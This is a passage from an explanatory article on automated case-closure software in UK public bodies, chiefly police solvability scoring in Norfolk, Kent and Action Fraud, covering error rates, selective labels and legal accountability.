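# When a machine recommendation closes a case: automated decision systems in public administration and who answers for them

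## What it means for a machine recommendation to close a case

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person's case. Public bodies use these systems when they have many cases and few staff to sort them. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2024) gives British examples: the Home Office graded visa applications by risk, the Department for Work and Pensions chose which welfare claims to investigate, and local councils took algorithmic advice on children's social care. According to the Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*, the charity's register listed 55 tools in administrative decision-making by 2025.

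Some of these systems act alone and others only advise an official. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, covers both kinds as "automated decision making" in its work plan, the *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) also includes technology that assists a decision. Advice can matter as much as an order when it leads to a closure, the act that ends an agency's work on a case. A police force closes a case when it files away a crime report, and a welfare office does so when it cancels a benefit.

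### One burglary, from the call to the letter

In a hypothetical but ordinary burglary, a woman comes home to a forced back door and a missing laptop and calls the police. A call handler takes the details, and an officer visits and writes up the scene. Software scores the report and recommends closing the case, and nobody objects. Eighteen days after the force recorded the crime, she receives a letter saying that the police have found no suspect and have closed the case. Eighteen days was the median time to an outcome for residential burglary in the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). Between the call and the letter, the decision can pass from people to software at five points: the recording of data, the scoring, the threshold, the default when nobody acts, and the wording of the letter.

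Software can score only what someone has entered in a form it can process. In *Solving burglary offences*, Olphin, Bandyopadhyay and Banerjee (2019) built a model from 9,655 burglaries that one UK force recorded between April 2012 and May 2015. They collected 253 variables, of which 185 came from police systems. The other 68 were in officers' free-text notes and had to be coded by hand before the researchers reduced the full list to the 40 variables with real explanatory power. If an officer records only in the notes that a neighbour saw a van, and the software reads only the tick-boxes, it will score the burglary as if there were no witness. Isaacs (1967), whose figures Olphin and colleagues cite, found that police solved 86% of crimes in which the victim named a suspect and 12% of the others, so a call handler who forgets to ask whether the victim knows who did it may already have determined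 the score.

The software may assess a case by applying a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as "close any theft below a certain value if there is no named suspect". Police forces used such rules long before anyone talked of algorithms. The trade magazine Professional Security reported that some forces told inspectors they had once screened out low-value theft and minor criminal damage (closed the reports at the first sorting stage, before any fuller investigation). The software may instead use a statistical model, built from past cases with known results. Its builders calculate which features went with success and give each one a weight, and the weights that apply to a new case produce its score. Sales distinguishes models whose variables people have chosen, where an analyst can point to each weight, from learning algorithms that find their own patterns and attach no explanatory power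 to particular variables. An official can show the victim a fixed rule, which may still be a bad one, but may have nothing comparable to show her if the software used a learning algorithm.

Before a score can close a case, someone must choose the threshold, the value at which the recommendation changes from "close" to "investigate". Paine, who studied burglary in the Thames Valley force, presents this as a choice for police leaders, who must balance resources against solved crimes. On his analysis, the force would have had to investigate just over 40% of its burglaries. A higher threshold frees detectives but leaves more solvable burglaries uninvestigated, and no calculation can determine how many of those are worth giving up to free a detective's time. The woman's case may therefore close because of a staffing decision that managers made months before her break-in, even though the result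 appears on the officer's screen as a fact about her burglary.

Once the recommendation exists, the force can set the file to close by default unless an officer steps in, or to stay open until an officer closes it. The score and threshold are the same in both arrangements, but in the first a case can close simply because officers are too busy to review it. The same choice separates full automation, where the output takes effect without anyone handling the individual case, from decision support, where an official receives the output as advice and decides. Sales describes an arrangement in between, with a human "over the loop" who watches the whole system but takes no part in individual cases.

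Police record a case like this one as outcome 18, "investigation complete - no suspect identified", which the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales technical annex* explains as a crime "investigated as far as reasonably possible". The outcome groups in the Home Office's statistics concern suspects, evidence, victims' wishes and the public interest, but none records whether software recommended the closure. A letter that follows the code can correctly tell the woman that no suspect was identified without telling her that a score existed or which facts went into it.

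### Why agencies automate the sorting

Police were closing many cases like hers anyway. Forces in England and Wales recorded about 4.4 million offences against victims in the year to March 2026 and closed 40.9% of them, roughly 1.8 million, because they had identified no suspect, according to the Home Office. For theft the share was 69.4%. *An inspection into how effectively the police investigate crime* (2025), a study of volume crime by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, concluded that forces need more officers and staff, and interviewees described extraordinarily high workloads, according to a summary from Norfolk's elected police and crime commissioner. A person or a machine therefore has to choose which reports get a detective.

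A theory also explains why choosing which cases to investigate should help. Eck (1983), as Olphin and colleagues recount, tested three ideas about what solves a burglary or robbery: the circumstances alone, detectives' effort alone, or a mixture in which some cases solve themselves, some need detective work and some can't be solved with any reasonable effort. His results favoured the mixture, which he called the triage hypothesis. If he was right, working on hopeless cases leaves police less time for victims they could help.

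Unaided human sorting has a poor record. Professional Security reported that HMIC, as the inspectorate was then called, found forces that recorded, closed and filed crimes on the same day, sometimes within minutes of the call, and in the vast majority of those cases had no further contact with the victim. The 2025 inspection raised the complaint that forces that had dropped their screening-out policies achieved the same effect by failing to investigate. Things have not obviously improved since. By September 2026, inspectors had rated none of 13 forces good at investigating crime, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026).

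Software is attractive partly because it gives the same answer to the same facts at any hour. Sales adds that designers can make it keep a good audit trail, which a sergeant's hunch does not provide. In its *Algorithm use in the criminal justice system report*, the Law Society accepts the gains in efficiency and consistency but warns against using algorithms without questioning or explaining them. On accuracy, Olphin and colleagues rely on Grove and Meehl (1996), who reviewed 136 studies in many fields and concluded that statistical prediction almost always equals or beats practitioners' judgment. That is strong evidence for statistical prediction in general, but researchers can compare the accuracy of two predictions only if they know what actually happened, and after a burglary case is closed, often nobody can know.

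### The mistake that produces no evidence

Suppose ten burglary reports arrive, and detectives would solve two of them, numbers 3 and 8, if they investigated all ten. The software recommends investigating numbers 3, 5 and 9 and closing the other seven. Detectives solve number 3 but not 5 or 9. Number 8 is a false negative, meaning a case that the system marks as not worth pursuing but that would have succeeded if pursued.

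The recommendations were right in seven cases out of ten, and six of the seven closures were sound, but the force lost half of the burglaries it could have solved. All these figures describe the same morning's work, so a claim that a system is "accurate" means little until one knows which figure it refers to. Olphin and colleagues make this complaint about an older screening model, Eck (1979), which predicted the outcome correctly in 85% of burglaries but wrongly filed 6% of cases. Some forces solve only about 11% of their burglaries, and for them, losing six solvable cases in every hundred reports would take away more than half of their successes.

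The force in the example cannot calculate any of this, because it does not know about number 8. It sees two wasted investigations, which cost detectives' hours and may prompt a complaint from their managers. It also sees seven closed files with no suspect in any of them, exactly as the software forecast. The notation in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) fits the problem neatly. Let Y\* be 1 if investigation would solve the case and 0 if it would not, and let Z be 1 if the force investigates and 0 if it closes the report. The result on file is then

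Y = Z × Y\*.

For every closed report Z is 0, so Y is 0 whatever the value of Y\*. Number 8 therefore looks the same as the six hopeless cases. If the force later trains a new model on its files and treats "unsolved" as "unsolvable", it trains the model to repeat the mistake.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. It arises wherever an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) singles out decisions that screen people in or out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child protection, where agencies learn whether a child later entered foster care only for the reports they investigated. A wrongful arrest is easier to catch because the suspect has a lawyer and reason to protest. A claimant whose benefit is cancelled notices the missing money, but the burglary victim cannot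 tell whether a closed case could have been solved.

Statistical methods can correct only part of the problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here, and they propose filling in some of the missing data with cases on which experts decide consistently. Correction is harder when the earlier decision-maker had unrecorded information, such as an officer's impression that a neighbour was nervous.

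The direct remedy is to investigate some cases that the software would close, because otherwise nobody can calculate how often it closes them wrongly. In *Hold them or fold them*, a study of minor violence outside domestic settings, police fully investigated 788 randomly selected cases, including 428 that the tool under test would have screened out. They solved 22 cases, 19 from the 360 that the tool recommended for investigation and three from the 428. The tool would therefore have wrongly closed fewer than one in a hundred of the cases it screened out, which is a good argument for using it, since most of the extra investigations solved nothing. But those three cases were also about 14% of all the solved cases, and with numbers this small the true share could be a good deal higher or lower.

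Inspectors have since asked police forces for a less demanding check on closures. They recommended that by the end of September 2025 every chief constable should monitor the share of recorded crime that goes to an investigator and make sure that decisions not to assign one are appropriate (reproduced in Cheshire PCC, 2025).

### How advice becomes the decision

Suppose the force in the burglary example insists on decision support, so a sergeant must confirm every closure. Her screen opens with "close" already selected. She has sixty reports to clear in an eight-hour shift, which leaves eight minutes for each if she does nothing else. The system shows her the recommendation but not the score, so she cannot tell whether a report just missed the threshold or fell far below it. She can agree with one click and no explanation, but to keep the case open she must type a justification and may later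 have to defend the detective's time.

She keeps the formal power to decide, but these features together make the recommendation a de facto decision, meaning that it settles the outcome in practice. She may be conscientious and still accept the recommendations, because each acceptance is reasonable given the time she has and the effort an override would take.

Officials may also defer to software because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which experimenters have tested for in officials. A sergeant with a light workload and the full score in front of her could still trust the software too much. More time and a better-designed screen would help officials who are rushed or shown too little, but might do little for automation bias. A manager cannot tell which problem is present from a low override rate, meaning the share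 of recommendations that officials change. The rate could also be low because the software is usually right.

Sales suggests that for a court to accept that a person had truly decided, an agency would need to show that the official exercised meaningful oversight and not "a token gesture", had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. The sergeant has the authority but lacks the time and probably the data. A second signature alone provides little assurance, even when no software is involved. Inspectors who examined case files for HMICFRS's *Police performance* found investigations with no supervision at all, and supervisors who had signed off poor plans.

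### The duties that public law places on the decision-maker

English public law developed to hold human officials to account, and the Law Commission points out that no specific legal framework governs the state's use of automated decisions. The older principles still apply. When Parliament gives an official a choice, the official must actually make it. She may follow a general policy, but she must stay willing to listen to someone whose case does not fit. If she refuses to, a court can strike down her decision for what lawyers call fettering her discretion. A sergeant who confirms every "close" because the system recommended it comes near to making the same error.

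Under a related principle, a person named by statute to make a decision cannot delegate it. The 1943 *Carltona* case recognised an exception that allows civil servants to act in their minister's name, but Sales cautions against assuming that this exception covers software. A decision-maker may lawfully take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the answer. Sales cites a case in which the Home Secretary erred by acting as a "rubber stamp" for the advice of others. The Law Commission considers it unresolved whether a public body may use an automated system to perform a particular statutory function.

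An affected person's options depend on what she knows. Notice tells her that the agency has decided, on what basis, and how to challenge the decision. Reasons explain why it decided as it did, but English law imposes no general duty to give them; the duty arises when a statute creates it or fairness in the circumstances demands it. Grace (2023), in *Exploring algorithmic justice for policing data analytics in the United Kingdom*, wants enforceable transparency standards for police algorithms because people can contest only what they can see. He observes that tools that rank crimes by solvability can threaten victims' access to justice, and that one such tool has drawn far less public scrutiny than the better-known systems that score offenders.

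A person who learns enough to object may have several routes. She can ask the agency to review its decision, and the Law Commission notes that these internal reviews settle many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do. Where Parliament has provided an appeal, a tribunal can usually reconsider the decision and replace it with the right one. Judicial review is narrower because the judge asks whether the agency had the power to act, followed a fair procedure and stayed within the range of reasonable responses, not whether its decision was the best one.

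Judicial review also has a short time limit. The claimant must apply promptly, and no later than three months after her grounds arose. Sales thinks that gathering evidence about an opaque system in that time may be impossible, and he urges judges to extend the limit in suitable cases. He adds that where an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and send it back to a human official. The woman with the forced door may run out of time before she discovers that software had any part in closing her case.

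## Norfolk and Kent: police software that scores whether a crime can be solved

In 2018 Norfolk's police force tested a program that assessed each reported burglary and recommended whether officers should make further enquiries. According to the BBC's *Norfolk Police could use computer to decide burglary investigations*, an academic working with the University of Cambridge had developed the program from data on thousands of burglaries, and it used 29 factors to assess each case. Officers visited the scene and filed a report before the program was used.

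Kent Police had begun using a similar tool in January of that year for minor assaults and public order offences. Kent's chief constable and two of his officers later co-wrote a paper that included the formula and the error counts, so anyone can check the arithmetic. A newspaper brought Norfolk's trial to public attention, and there is much less on record about it.

### Norfolk's trial and the argument over closed cases

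The Mail on Sunday claimed, according to the BBC, that Norfolk police had "quietly closed" hundreds of burglary cases based on their likely outcome, implying that victims had not learned why. The force replied that staff oversaw every case and could override the algorithm. Chief Superintendent Nick Davidson denied that officers would follow it "blindly" and said there were plenty of checks to prevent that.

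Both accounts could be true, because the newspaper described what had happened to the cases and the force described its staff's power to override the software. The BBC did not report how often staff used that power.

The scale of the claim is plausible. Norfolk had fewer than five domestic burglaries a day, or at most about 150 a month, so a trial lasting several months could have produced hundreds of closures. But the force was closing cases early long before it had an algorithm. In 2008/09 it dismissed 17,139 of 49,171 reported crimes as unsolvable within a few hours, according to the Great Yarmouth Mercury, and the share had been higher the year before. Those closures included more than half of the burglaries outside people's homes. Home burglaries also went unsolved even when the software wasn't involved. The Diss Mercury reported that Norfolk police identified no suspect in seven out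 of ten cases in the year to March 2021. To measure what the software changed, one would therefore need to know which of the closed cases staff would otherwise have kept open, and a count of closures doesn't show that.

One member of the public requested more information under the Freedom of Information Act. Norfolk disclosed how many burglaries the algorithm had analysed but refused the rest of the request, saying that answering it would exceed the Act's cost limit. The requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act. The ICO's decision notice of 28 January 2019, *Norfolk Constabulary* (2019), upheld the refusal. The Commissioner also found that Norfolk had broken the Act by failing to help the requester narrow his questions, but she ordered no remedy, so the finding got him no more information.

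Norfolk released only one figure, the number of cases analysed. Testing the newspaper's claim would also require knowing how many cases the program recommended closing, how many of those cases staff closed, and how many victims learned that software had played a part.

Davidson had told the BBC that the force would evaluate the results after the trial's expected end in October, then decide whether to keep using the program. Norfolk does not appear to have published an evaluation. The Diss Mercury later reported that the force had "ditched" the technology, without giving a date or a reason. The program may have missed too many solvable burglaries, saved too little time or attracted too much bad publicity, but there is no public evidence for one explanation over the others.

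In November 2018 the policing minister, Nick Hurd, wrote that forces must properly communicate to victims any decision not to investigate further, even when they close a case soon after recording it. Root (2018), in *Policing minister*, reported his statement in the context of forces using algorithms to filter out crimes that are harder to solve.

### What a burglary model can and cannot predict

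Olphin and colleagues' burglary model gives a fair idea of what a program like Norfolk's could do. Their final formula has 29 terms, and Norfolk's program has 29 factors. But they do not name the force that supplied their data, and the match could be a coincidence.

The researchers built the model on half of their 9,655 burglary cases and tested it on the other half. The facts most strongly linked to a solved case were an arrest, any information about a suspect, discovery of the burglary less than an hour after the property was last known to be safe, and recovered DNA. A lack of CCTV was strongly linked to an unsolved case. The researchers left arrests out of the formula because police must investigate anyway when they have someone in custody. They also removed burglaries that officers had solved during the first visit, because those cases didn't need a forecast.

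In this model a higher score means a less promising case, and a force closes every case that scores above its chosen cut-off. Olphin and colleagues tested two cut-offs. At 3.2, the force would have investigated 93% of the solvable burglaries and cut its workload by 33.5%, or about 1,049 investigations a year. At 2.8, it would have cut its workload by 42.2%, or 1,321 investigations, but investigated only 87% of the solvable burglaries. The lower cut-off would therefore have avoided another 272 investigations a year, but nearly doubled the share of solvable cases closed without investigation, from 7% to 13%. The researchers call wrongly closed cases "disappointed victims" and leave the choice of cut-off to police leaders.

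A model built from past results partly reflects how hard the police tried to solve past cases. If a force rarely followed up a certain kind of lead, that lead will look useless in its data. Coupe, in *Evaluating the effects of resources and solvability on burglary detection*, found that the features of a burglary determine whether police may be able to solve it, but that success also depends on how much time officers put in. Olphin and colleagues' model classed as solvable many burglaries that the force had never solved. They reasonably hope that detectives would solve some of these if they had fewer hopeless cases.

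The quality of the first response also matters, because evidence lost at that stage can't raise the score later. In HMICFRS's *The police response to burglary, robbery and other acquisitive crime*, inspectors expressed concern that forces too often missed opportunities when victims first reported crimes. They also warned that screening volume crime can overlook the harm that offences like burglary cause.

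Harm and solvability are separate, and Olphin and colleagues found no significant link between a victim's vulnerability and the chance of solving the case. They suggest that vulnerable victims might gain more from support and security advice than from an investigation that will fail. Kent instead asked about vulnerability separately, after its software had calculated the score.

### Kent's eight questions

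*The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) explains why Kent Police wanted the tool of that name. Recorded violence and public order offences in England and Wales had doubled in five years, mainly because the rules for recording crime had changed, while the number of charges and cautions had barely moved. Minor assaults also take a lot of police work relative to the harm they cause, because victim and suspect have usually met face to face and police often need to arrest and interview someone. Kent excluded domestic abuse, hate crime and more serious assaults from the tool.

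The researchers built a training sample of 1,004 cases from Kent's minor assault and public order cases of 2016. They randomly selected 482 cases that police had "detected", meaning that the suspect received a charge, a caution, a penalty notice or a community resolution, and 522 that police had filed without action. Experienced detectives read many of the files and recorded what the police knew at the end of the preliminary investigation. They ignored anything that came to light later, because that information would not be available to the tool.

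The next step was logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each of several facts changes the odds of a yes-or-no result. McFadzien and colleagues dropped facts that made no clear difference. They also dropped two that did seem to matter, on the ground that using them would damage the tool's legitimacy. Cases with a drunk victim were less likely to end in a detection, but the researchers thought it "highly unpalatable" to treat drunk and sober victims differently. The other was who had reported the crime. Eight facts remained:

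| Fact at the end of the preliminary investigation | Weight in the formula | Effect on the odds of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has named a suspect | 3.464 | × 32 |
| The victim supports a prosecution | 2.387 | × 11 |
| There is forensic evidence | 1.904 | × 6.7 |
| The victim or a witness reported within 28 days | 1.606 | × 5 |
| There is evidence from police officers | 1.413 | × 4.1 |
| There is useful CCTV | 0.6758 | × 2.0 |
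| The case is linked to others | 0.6293 | × 1.9 |
| A witness is cooperating | 0.3799 | × 1.5 |

To score a case, the software starts at −6.758 and adds the weight of every fact that is present. It then converts the total, x, to a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A man who is punched outside a takeaway might report it the next morning, name the person who hit him and say he wants a prosecution. The total for his case is −6.758 + 3.464 + 2.387 + 1.606 = 0.699, which gives a score of 0.67. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the software recommends an investigation.

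If the victim can't name his attacker, or nobody asks him to, the score drops to 0.06. CCTV, a cooperating witness and a link to another case together raise it only to 0.25. Without a named suspect, a case needs forensic evidence or evidence from a police officer to reach the threshold. The victim's attitude matters nearly as much. If he names the attacker but is unwilling to support a prosecution, perhaps out of fear, the score is 0.16.

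After a standard correction for the makeup of the training sample, a score of 0.5 means roughly a one-in-eight chance of detection, not an even chance. Detected cases made up 48% of the sample but only about 12% of the 2016 cases from which the researchers drew it. At 2016 rates, the threshold was therefore fairly generous to victims. McFadzien and colleagues point out that any force can lower it further to miss fewer solvable cases, if it accepts more failed investigations.

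### From the score to "close"

Kent put the tool into daily use on 3 January 2018, after a three-month local pilot. Staff in the force control room reviewed each preliminary investigation at their desks and answered the eight questions. A person therefore had to look at each report before the software could score it. Action Fraud, the national fraud reporting centre, instead used a scoring matrix to sort reports before anyone had read them.

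If the score reached the threshold, the software recommended allocating the case to an investigator. If it did not, the user had to answer a second set of questions about the public interest, which experienced Kent officers had written:

- Do police records carry a warning marker for the victim, showing involvement in earlier crimes as victim or otherwise?
- Has the same suspect victimised this person before, or has the person been a victim of any crime in the past 12 months?
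- Is the person entitled to enhanced support under the victims' code?
- Was there a position of trust between victim and suspect?
- If there is a named suspect, does he have a criminal history, and is he on bail or on licence from prison?

A single yes to some of these questions sent the case to a supervisor, while others required two yes answers. The software then displayed one of three recommendations: allocate the case for further investigation, close it pending further evidence, or send it to a supervisor for review.

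McFadzien and colleagues present this as a way of supporting human judgment. They write that a low score is used to "trigger a police professional's review" and that the tool does not replace people with a robot. That is accurate when the second set of questions raises a concern. A supervisor then weighs the score and the victim's circumstances, and can send the case to an investigator, refer the victim to another service or close the file. But their flow chart also shows that when the score is low and the answers raise no concern, the case goes straight to filing without a supervisor seeing it. Only the control-room user, who has just answered the questions and sees "close" on the screen, could stop the closure.

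The software shows that user only the recommendation and stores the score in a database. A prompt report with no other evidence scores 0.01, while one from a willing victim, with CCTV, a cooperating witness and a police officer's evidence but no named suspect, scores 0.43. If neither case raises a public-interest concern, the user sees the same recommendation for both, although the second is one piece of evidence away from an investigation. A user who knew that might call the victim again before closing the case.

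Hiding the score may keep users from changing an answer to push a case across the threshold, or from giving a precise-looking decimal more weight than it deserves. McFadzien and colleagues do not give Kent's reason for hiding it. They also do not report how many low-scoring cases went to supervisors or how many of those the supervisors kept open, so nobody outside the force can calculate an override rate. Nor do they say what Kent told the victims of closed cases.

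### How many solvable cases the tool missed

To test the formula, the researchers drew a fresh random sample of 931 cases from 2016, of which police had detected 139, or about 15%. They compared the software's recommendation for each case with what had actually happened:

| | Police had detected the case | Police had not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above 0.5 | 113 | 176 | 289 |
| Score below 0.5 | 26 | 616 | 642 |
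| Total | 139 | 792 | 931 |

The formula works better than chance. Police had solved 113 (39%) of the 289 cases that it would have sent to an investigator. Kent could have expected about 43 solved cases in a random selection of the same size.

The 26 cases in the lower left are the false negatives, in which police had caught someone but the software would have recommended closing the file or, at most, sending it to a supervisor. McFadzien and colleagues give their rate as 2.8%, which is 26 out of all 931 cases. The same 26 are 4% of the 642 low-scoring cases and 19% of the 139 cases that police had solved.

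Each of these percentages is correct and useful for a different purpose. A manager assessing the risk of closing a typical low-scoring case needs the 4%. For a victim whose case could be solved, the chance of that case scoring below the threshold is 19%. The 2.8% is the least informative, because most of the 931 cases were never going to be solved. A program that closed every case unexamined would be wrong in at most 15% of them.

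The paper also uses different measures for its two tests. On the training sample, McFadzien and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 13%, or 63 missed cases out of 482 solved ones. By the same measure, the rate in the second test was 19%, a rise that is expected when a formula is applied to cases not used to build it. The 2.8% figure from the second test is calculated differently, and could lead readers to conclude that the tool did far better on new cases. The abstract has a related slip. It says the model correctly forecast 97% of the cases that would not be solved, but 616 of the 792 unsolved cases, or 78%, scored below the threshold.

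Some of the 26 might still have been investigated, because the public-interest questions would have sent a few to a supervisor and police can reopen a closed case when new evidence arrives. But the 139 includes only cases that police solved in 2016 with the effort they made at the time. Any others they could have solved are among the 792, where a recommendation to close them counts as correct.

### Why live detections were so much lower

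In the first six months of 2018, Kent's staff used the tool 7,947 times. The software recommended an investigation in 3,427 cases, or 43%, compared with 31% in the test. Police detected 175 of those cases, or 5%, although the test had led Kent to expect 39%.

McFadzien and colleagues report both results but do not explain the gap. It is too large to be chance and may have several causes.

One possible explanation is that different people answered the questions. For the test, researchers coded facts from old files without time pressure, and detectives did much of the reading. In live use, control-room staff answered from fresh reports during a working day. The staff may have been more willing to record that a victim supported a prosecution or that someone had named a suspect, which would push more cases over the threshold without making them easier to solve. The rise from 31% to 43% fits this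 explanation. So does the fact that one of the two most common scores was 0.67, which a case gets for a prompt report, a willing victim and a named suspect, with nothing else.

The mix of cases may also have changed. The 2016 data cover some 24,000 cases in a year, while the tool handled fewer than 8,000 in half a year, although recorded violence was still rising, so some cases evidently did not pass through it. If these included arrests at the scene, which often lead to a quick charge, the live sample would be missing the easiest cases in the 2016 data. Olphin and colleagues guarded against this by removing burglaries solved at the first visit. McFadzien and colleagues describe removing later information from their files but do not mention removing cases that were already solved.

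A third possibility is that investigators did less with the cases they received. Recommending that a case be allocated does not give detectives more time to work on it, and Coupe's burglary research suggests that solvable cases stay unsolved without resources.

The formula still put cases in roughly the right order, but the chance of detection at any given score had fallen a long way. Cases with higher scores ended in detection more often, and above 0.9 the detection rate passed 10%. Within the allocated group, the highest-scoring quarter had 2.7 times the detection rate of the lowest-scoring quarter.

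A quarter of the detected cases scored below 0.75, and so did half of the 3,252 allocated cases that police failed to detect. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would have avoided about 1,600 failed investigations in Kent and lost about 44 detections, or 37 investigations avoided for each detection lost. Some managers would accept that trade and some victims would be appalled by it, but Kent could only have considered it after seeing the live results. The researchers had described 0.5 as a starting point that could be refined later.

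The live results provide almost no information about the cases that scored below 0.5. A few ended in detections, mostly because police reopened the file when CCTV or a suspect's name turned up. A few more detections came through the public-interest questions. For the rest, as with any closed case, the files cannot show whether the recommendation was right.

### Sending closed cases to detectives anyway

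McFadzien and the criminologist Lawrence Sherman addressed this gap in *Hold them or fold them* (2021), the experiment described earlier. Police fully investigated a random sample of cases whatever the tool recommended, so the results are a fair guide to what a force loses by closing low-scoring cases. McFadzien and Sherman call the procedure a "maintenance pathway" and intend forces to repeat it to notice if a formula goes out of date.

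Its results are easiest to read beside the earlier ones:

| | Test on 2016 cases | Live use, January to June 2018 | Random check, published in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 931 | 7,947 | 788 |
| Recommended for investigation | 289 (31%) | 3,427 (43%) | 360 (46%) |
| Detected among those | 113 (39%) | 175 (5%) | 19 (5%) |
| Not recommended | 642 | 4,520 | 428 |
| Detected among those | 26 (4%) | a small number, mostly after reopening | 3 (0.7%) |

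In the random check, police investigated all 788 cases and detected only 22, or 2.8%, compared with 15% in the 2016 sample. Closing cases on the tool's advice therefore can't explain the fall in detections since the original test. Either the cases reaching the tool had become much harder to solve, or full investigations had become less effective.

McFadzien and Sherman conclude that the tool had become more accurate than in the original tests three years earlier. The share of low-scoring cases that proved solvable fell from 4% to 0.7%, but that share also falls when police solve fewer cases of every kind, even if the formula is no better at separating solvable cases from unsolvable ones. A comparison of cases above and below the threshold shows no sign of improvement. Those above it were about ten times as likely to end in detection in the 2016 test, and between seven and eight times as likely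 in the random check.

The tool missed 14% of the solvable cases this time, compared with 19% before. The 95% confidence interval for the new figure runs from about 3% to 35%, so the experiment does not show that the miss rate changed.

The result strongly supports closing most low-scoring cases. Police had to investigate about 143 of them for each detection, compared with 19 cases above the threshold. A force with too few investigators would struggle to justify assigning them to low-scoring cases over higher-scoring ones, unless something about the victim or the suspect made a case important despite its low score. The result covers minor violence other than domestic abuse, and forces should not apply it to burglary, where the evidence and the harm are different.

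### The authors' case for the tool

McFadzien and colleagues argue that the tool does more than save time. Before it, they say, a victim's chance of an investigation could depend on where in Kent she lived and which officer picked up her report. With the tool, staff ask the same questions about every eligible case, and the database keeps the answers for later audit. They also argue that the tool can benefit people who never come into contact with it, because time saved on unsolvable scuffles can go to preventing or investigating serious violence.

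The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing, the consultancy behind the tool, also says in *Research and Consultancy* that an early forecast helps a force to have honest conversations with victims, instead of promising more than it can deliver, and to direct them to other support. Many victims would probably prefer a prompt and truthful no to weeks of silence. But this benefit depends on the force having that conversation, and the software's recommendation to close a case does not ensure that it will.

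The argument from consistency is partly right. Identical answers produce identical scores, but two control-room users may answer differently about the same victim. If the victim says he would support a prosecution "as long as he doesn't find out it was me", one user may tick yes and the other no, and that tick multiplies the odds by 11. The variation that the tool removes from officers' decisions can therefore return when users enter the data.

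The claim that the tool predicts better than officers' professional judgment has less support. Neither study had officers sort the same cases without the software, so nobody knows how many of the 26 missed cases an experienced sergeant would have kept open, or how many of the 113 she would have closed. Research in other fields makes it likely that the formula would predict better, but Kent did not test this.

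People with ties to EBIT or Kent Police ran the tests. McFadzien developed EBIT as a research manager at the consultancy, according to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Meet the Team*. His three co-authors in 2020 were Kent officers, including the chief constable, Alan Pughsley. Kent Police also gave financial support to the 2021 experiment. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and the authors published enough detail for others to recalculate their error rates. But they left the 19% out of the abstract, where an independent evaluator might have included it.

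### Who uses solvability scoring now

The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing states that it has designed, tested and built crime-sorting algorithms for Kent and three other forces, Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset, using each force's own data. This does not establish whether any of the four was using one in 2025 or 2026, for which crimes, or with what threshold. A force's past use is a poor guide to its present practice, since Norfolk had reportedly abandoned its program by the time its chief constable endorsed the national pledge to visit every burgled home.

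Kent has disclosed the most about how such a tool works. Its formula is published, so a victim who knew how the control room had answered the eight questions could work out her own score with a calculator. She would first have to know that the force had used the tool on her case. The published formula dates from 2020, and a force can change its weights or threshold without publishing the new ones. For the other three, the consultancy's page gives no formula, error rate or count of closed cases.

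Avon and Somerset's record with other software suggests how hard it can be to learn more. That force also used models that score people, for instance on their risk of reoffending, rather than on whether a crime can be solved. Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* recounts that journalists needed hundreds of pages from public records requests to piece together how those models worked, and found that at least two had been quietly dropped. When another requester asked about the reoffending model, the force answered only in part. In the ICO's decision *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (23 July 2025), the Commissioner found that the force had broken the Freedom of Information Act and ordered it to respond to the points it had left out.

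## Action Fraud: fraud reports closed before anyone read them

Action Fraud was the national centre for reporting fraud and cyber crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland until December 2025, when Report Fraud replaced it. Unlike Kent's tool, Action Fraud's software scored reports before anyone read them, and people then read only some of them.

There was good reason to collect fraud reports in one place, because otherwise a gang could cheat one victim in each of a dozen towns without any police force noticing a pattern. HMICFRS's *Fraud* (2023) recounts that a government review in 2006 found that the 43 forces of England and Wales recorded fraud inconsistently and had trouble sharing what they knew. From April 2013 Action Fraud took the reports for every force, and a sister unit, the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, decided which ones to send out for investigation. Neither unit investigated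 crimes itself. City of London Police, the force for the capital's financial district, already ran the bureau and took over Action Fraud in 2014.

### From the form to a police force

Victims filled in an online form or phoned a call handler, who filled it in for them. The form had separate fields for the loss and details of the suspect, and a free-text box for describing what happened. Local police were supposed to take a case directly if they had arrested someone, if the crime was still under way or if there was a local suspect they could find.

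*The scale and drivers of attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime* (Scholes, 2018), a study for the Home Office, describes how the bureau sorted the reports. Its database, Know Fraud, linked reports with something in common, such as a suspect's name or bank account number, into networks. It then scored each network using a "scoring matrix", which gave points for information such as a suspect's bank details, telephone number or vehicle registration. A network of frauds that reached 15 points joined a queue for a crime reviewer, a member of the bureau's staff. The threshold for cyber-dependent crimes, such as hacking, was 5.

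A report with a low score could still join the queue if it met one of the "manual review" criteria. The name is misleading, because the software checked for most of these as well, and a reviewer became involved only afterwards. They covered five kinds of case:

- crimes in which police could almost certainly trace the offender, such as fraud by an employee
- new dangers that the bureau was watching for, such as online blackmail after reports of suicides
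- losses above £100,000, or £500 for cyber-dependent crimes
- types of fraud that police leaders had asked the bureau to study, such as pension scams
- victims whom call handlers had identified as vulnerable.

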